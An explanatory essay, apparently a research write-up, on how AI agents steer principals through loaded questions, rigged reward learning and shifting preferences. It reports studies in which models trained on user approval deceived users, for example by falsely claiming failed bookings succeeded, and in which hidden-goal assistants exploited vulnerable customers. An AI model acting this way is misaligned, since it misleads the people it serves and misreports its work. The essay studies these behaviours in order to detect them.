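If the agent asks "Short or long?", 65% of principals say "short", and its average reward is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 8.6. If it asks "Long or short?", only 35% say "short", and its average reward is 7.4. Training on this reward favours the first wording. Every principal still gets the report they asked for, but the agent now words its question to get the answer that gives it the higher reward.

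### Accidental and intended influence

Almost any wording can influence an answer a little. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention that can be used to tell whether an agent chose the wording for that reason. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

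Now suppose someone guaranteed the agent 65% "short" answers even with the options reversed. It would earn 8.6 either way and have no reason to keep its wording, so by this definition it intended the influence. An agent that always lists options alphabetically would put "long" first with or without the guarantee, so its influence on people is only a side effect. Researchers can apply the definition to a language model without settling whether the model has a mind, because the definition concerns how behaviour changes with circumstances.

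*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, even if it never discovers how. Influence is covert if people don't realise that the system is trying to change their minds. Covertness is a useful warning sign, but a poor guide in some cases. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which a person can recognise and still give in to.

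Changing what someone wants isn't always wrong. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that the difference between permissible change and manipulation depends partly on which preferences people want to have and how they want to acquire them. Someone may wish they enjoyed exercise and welcome an assistant's encouragement, but object if the assistant makes them ashamed of their body. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), about robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence can be acceptable if it helps people reach their own goals, and they can see it happening and are free to refuse.

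An agent could meet those conditions by saying, "I suggest a short report, because most of your readers will open it on a phone. Would you prefer a long one?" The principal can see the reason and reject it. If the agent only changes the order of the options, it gives no reason that the principal could examine.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while they pursue it. Their main example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker goal pays 10 and the doctor goal pays 1. The table shows what the child can expect to earn:

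| What the child knows about the parents | Asks the mother | Asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

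A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(goal | what the agent has seen) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen)

When the parents agree, the child is in either a banker world or a doctor world and can find out which by asking either parent. Asking is then ordinary learning by Bayes' rule.

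A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it will learn on average. When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes a banker if it asks her and a doctor if it asks him, and no fact about that world makes either goal the right one.

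A process is riggable if the agent can change the average. A child who knows that the parents disagree chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. It learns nothing from the answer, because it already knew what each parent would say. The agent that puts "short" first also rigs its learning process, because its wording raises the share of "short" answers from 35% to 65%.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

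An agent with a riggable process may even sacrifice reward to get the goal it prefers. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet losing that 1 makes the child worse off under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is guaranteed under every possible goal.

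### Aiming for the answer a neutral agent would have got

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In their example, people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, so the agent can write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been inside.

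An experiment tested this in a small grid. Money lies one step from the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one step in the opposite direction. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The default is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The "counterfactual" agent pursues the goal she would give, whether or not it asks her. The standard agent pursues whichever goal it hears first, and if it asks nobody, it treats the two goals as equally likely.

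| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
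| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears that answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer "doctor" would leave it with a goal worth only 1. An office agent could likewise avoid asking whether a report needs more detail because a yes would mean rewriting it. An agent can therefore steer what it learns by not asking, as well as by asking a loaded question.

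The remedy requires someone to choose the default. For the length of a report, the default could be a question that lists the options in random order. Half the principals in the example would answer "short" to that question, and the agent would have to estimate how each principal would have answered it.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for agents that act first and accept corrections. They can avoid it only if they treat each correction as evidence of something that was already true, as an assistance game requires.

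### The reply from assistance games

An agent's reward in an assistance game depends on what the human wants, so the agent gains nothing from a misleading answer and may lose by acting on it.

The career example shows the difference. Suppose banking is right for half of all children and medicine for the other half. The right career is worth 10 or 1, as before, and the wrong one is worth nothing. The mother says "banker" to every child, while the father always knows which career is right.

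| Whom the child asks | The answer becomes the goal | The answer is evidence of the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 10 | 5 |
| Father | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the answer becomes the goal, the child does best by asking the mother. If the answer is only evidence, hers is worthless, because she would have said the same either way. The child would still choose banking and be right half the time. Asking the father, who knows, is worth 0.5 more, so a child who treats answers as evidence prefers to ask him.

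This reply assumes the agent understands how people's answers relate to what they want. If the child wrongly believed the mother was well informed, it might ask her because she was nearer and end up in the wrong career. That would be a mistake rather than manipulation, because the child would gain nothing by it.

The reply also assumes that the principal has a settled preference for the agent to discover. In the report example, half the principals had none before the agent asked.

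### When the preferences themselves change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. Designers then have to decide which version of a person's preferences counts. For example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Learning more about Alice would not settle which request the assistant should follow.

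In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate the first one, so it is worth −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at 100. Showing him three is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while showing him none is worth 0. A system that maximizes Bob's total reward as he experiences it will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

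Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If an irreversible change in someone's preferences leads to a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause that change. Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution, because some kinds of influence earn reward immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now even though it loses the user's trust later.

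They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
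| Those at each moment, with the AI forbidden to change them | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| All sets the person could have, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

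Following the preferences someone would have had without the AI resembles the envelope remedy. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Derek to show how this approach can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An assistant that follows the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry, and he becomes unhappy.

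The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who hates their first exercise class and loves every later one, and many people would approve of an assistant that helped that person get through the first.

The reply from assistance games therefore covers only part of the report example. The agent has no reason to mislead principals who firmly want a long report, because giving them a short one would earn it less reward. But if principals have no settled preference, asking them may create one, and the agent can create whichever preference earns it the most reward.

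### Hiding information to learn a preference

Even an agent that shares the human's goals, and whose principal has fixed preferences, can have a reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which the human and the agent may each see only part of the situation. Extra information can't hurt someone deciding alone, on average, but it can hurt when there are two players, because what the human sees affects what she does, and the agent learns from what she does.

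In one example, a user has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal about whether a computer is designed for work on graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about which company made the CPU. The agent knows neither preference. Both computers are the CPU kind, so choosing between them would normally reveal only her weaker preference. If the agent makes one look like the GPU kind, she unknowingly reveals her stronger preference when she chooses, and the agent can use it when scheduling a later job for her.

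Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, the best possible result requires either such a disguise or a human who uses her choices as a code. This remains true if the agent can send her messages but she can't reply. If both can send messages freely, she can tell the agent her preferences directly, so the best result is possible even when she picks the computer she prefers and the agent hides nothing.

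The proof assumes that messages take no effort, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages do. Suppose the user loses 1 if she gets the wrong company's CPU and 10 if she gets the wrong kind of computer. If the agent had to guess which kind she wanted for the later job, it would lose 5 on average. Disguising the computers avoids that loss, and she loses at most 1. Asking her directly is better if she loses 0.2 by being asked, but worse if she loses 2. A high penalty on questions, meant to protect the principal from interruptions, could therefore give the agent a reason to deceive her to find out what she wants. The calculation leaves out what happens to her trust if she discovers the disguise.

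Human error gives the agent another reason to withhold information. In one example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7. A full manual explains which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary says only which is right. The user is more likely to make a mistake when the difference is small. Under OPEN's formula for noisy choices, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The agent therefore does better by giving her only the summary, and many people would consider that helpful.

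### Models trained on users' approval

Agents trained on approval have a more direct reason to steer people, because approval is their only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The model had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, such as encouraging self-destructive habits in users who rewarded it for doing so.

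In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible to this. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their background and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show the problem.

The booking conversations are the closest to ordinary requests for clarification. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked the user for more details, as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. These questions look like requests for clarification, but they helped the model avoid a bad rating.

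Attempts to fix this only partly succeeded. When another language model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about personal problems, adding safety examples did little even when they made up 75% of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

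The researchers simulated all the users and designed the users' ratings to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what such training can produce rather than how often it happens. They argue that training could produce the same behaviour even if only a small minority of real users gave such ratings.

Later work found similar effects when models compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

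A model can also steer people because the company that deploys it tells it to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as the reason.

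Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. In the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, at 2.1% or less.

To test whether the models took advantage of vulnerable customers, the researchers compared pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more often the models used that sentence as a reason or as pressure when given the secret instruction. In the open-source models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money trouble than for those without, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models did not target customers who said they knew little about the subject in this way. An agent can therefore use a customer's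 truthful answers about their circumstances against their interests.

Customers may not notice that an agent is steering them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they rated the advice as helpful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured models' attempts to manipulate people separately from the effects of those attempts, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, the results show that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

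### Questions that collect personal information

An agent's operator can also gain from the answers themselves. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot paired one of three language models with one of four behaviors. In one behavior, it acted as an ordinary chatbot. In the other three, it tried to get personal information by asking for it openly, by helping first and then asking, or by being sympathetic and supportive. Participants learned the purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data.

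More than 90% of people who talked to the chatbots built to collect information disclosed some. In a separate comparison, 24% did so on a voluntary form that promised a more personalised conversation. The form asked for everything at once, before the conversation began, so the chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't explain the whole difference.

The sympathetic chatbots collected less information than those that asked openly or helped first, but far more than the ordinary ones, and they caused little suspicion. People trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots, considered their questions about as relevant, and were no more likely to say they had given false information. People lied more often to the two more obvious kinds. Of the 40 participants whom the researchers caught giving false details, 33 had talked to one of those.

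The researchers had designed some of the most comfortable conversations in this trial to extract information, so a principal can't assume a question is harmless because it feels natural.

### Would the agent ask the same question if every answer suited it equally?

This test keeps each answer's consequences for the principal the same but makes the answers equally good for the agent and its operator. Suppose the agent in the report example earned 8 for either length. It would then earn 8 with either wording, so it would have no reason to put "short" first. If it switched to a random order once the payments were equal, it had been using the original order to steer people.

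The booking assistant also fails the test. Its tool had failed and admitting this would lower its rating, so it asked whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather. If a completed booking and an honest report of failure earned the same rating, it would have no reason to ask. An assistant that asks about the weather before every winter trip, whether or not its tool works, would pass.

Developers can run the test by changing the agent's instructions or rewards and comparing the questions it asks, much as Jiang and colleagues compared recommendations with and without a secret goal. Changing the instructions isn't enough if the agent learned to steer in training, because it may keep steering after the reward is gone. Developers then need to compare it with a version trained without that reward.

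Steering is much harder to judge from a single conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, which were right 79% of the time. But when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, programs trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from the company. Training them on several styles of instruction helped considerably.

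An agent can pass the test and still influence people by accident, so it also needs to word its questions fairly. The test also misses chatbots that collect personal information, because any truthful answer suits the collector. To catch these, the principal can check whether any answer would change what the agent does for them. For example, an agent about to send a report needs to know which team should get it, but the principal's age or income wouldn't change where the report goes.
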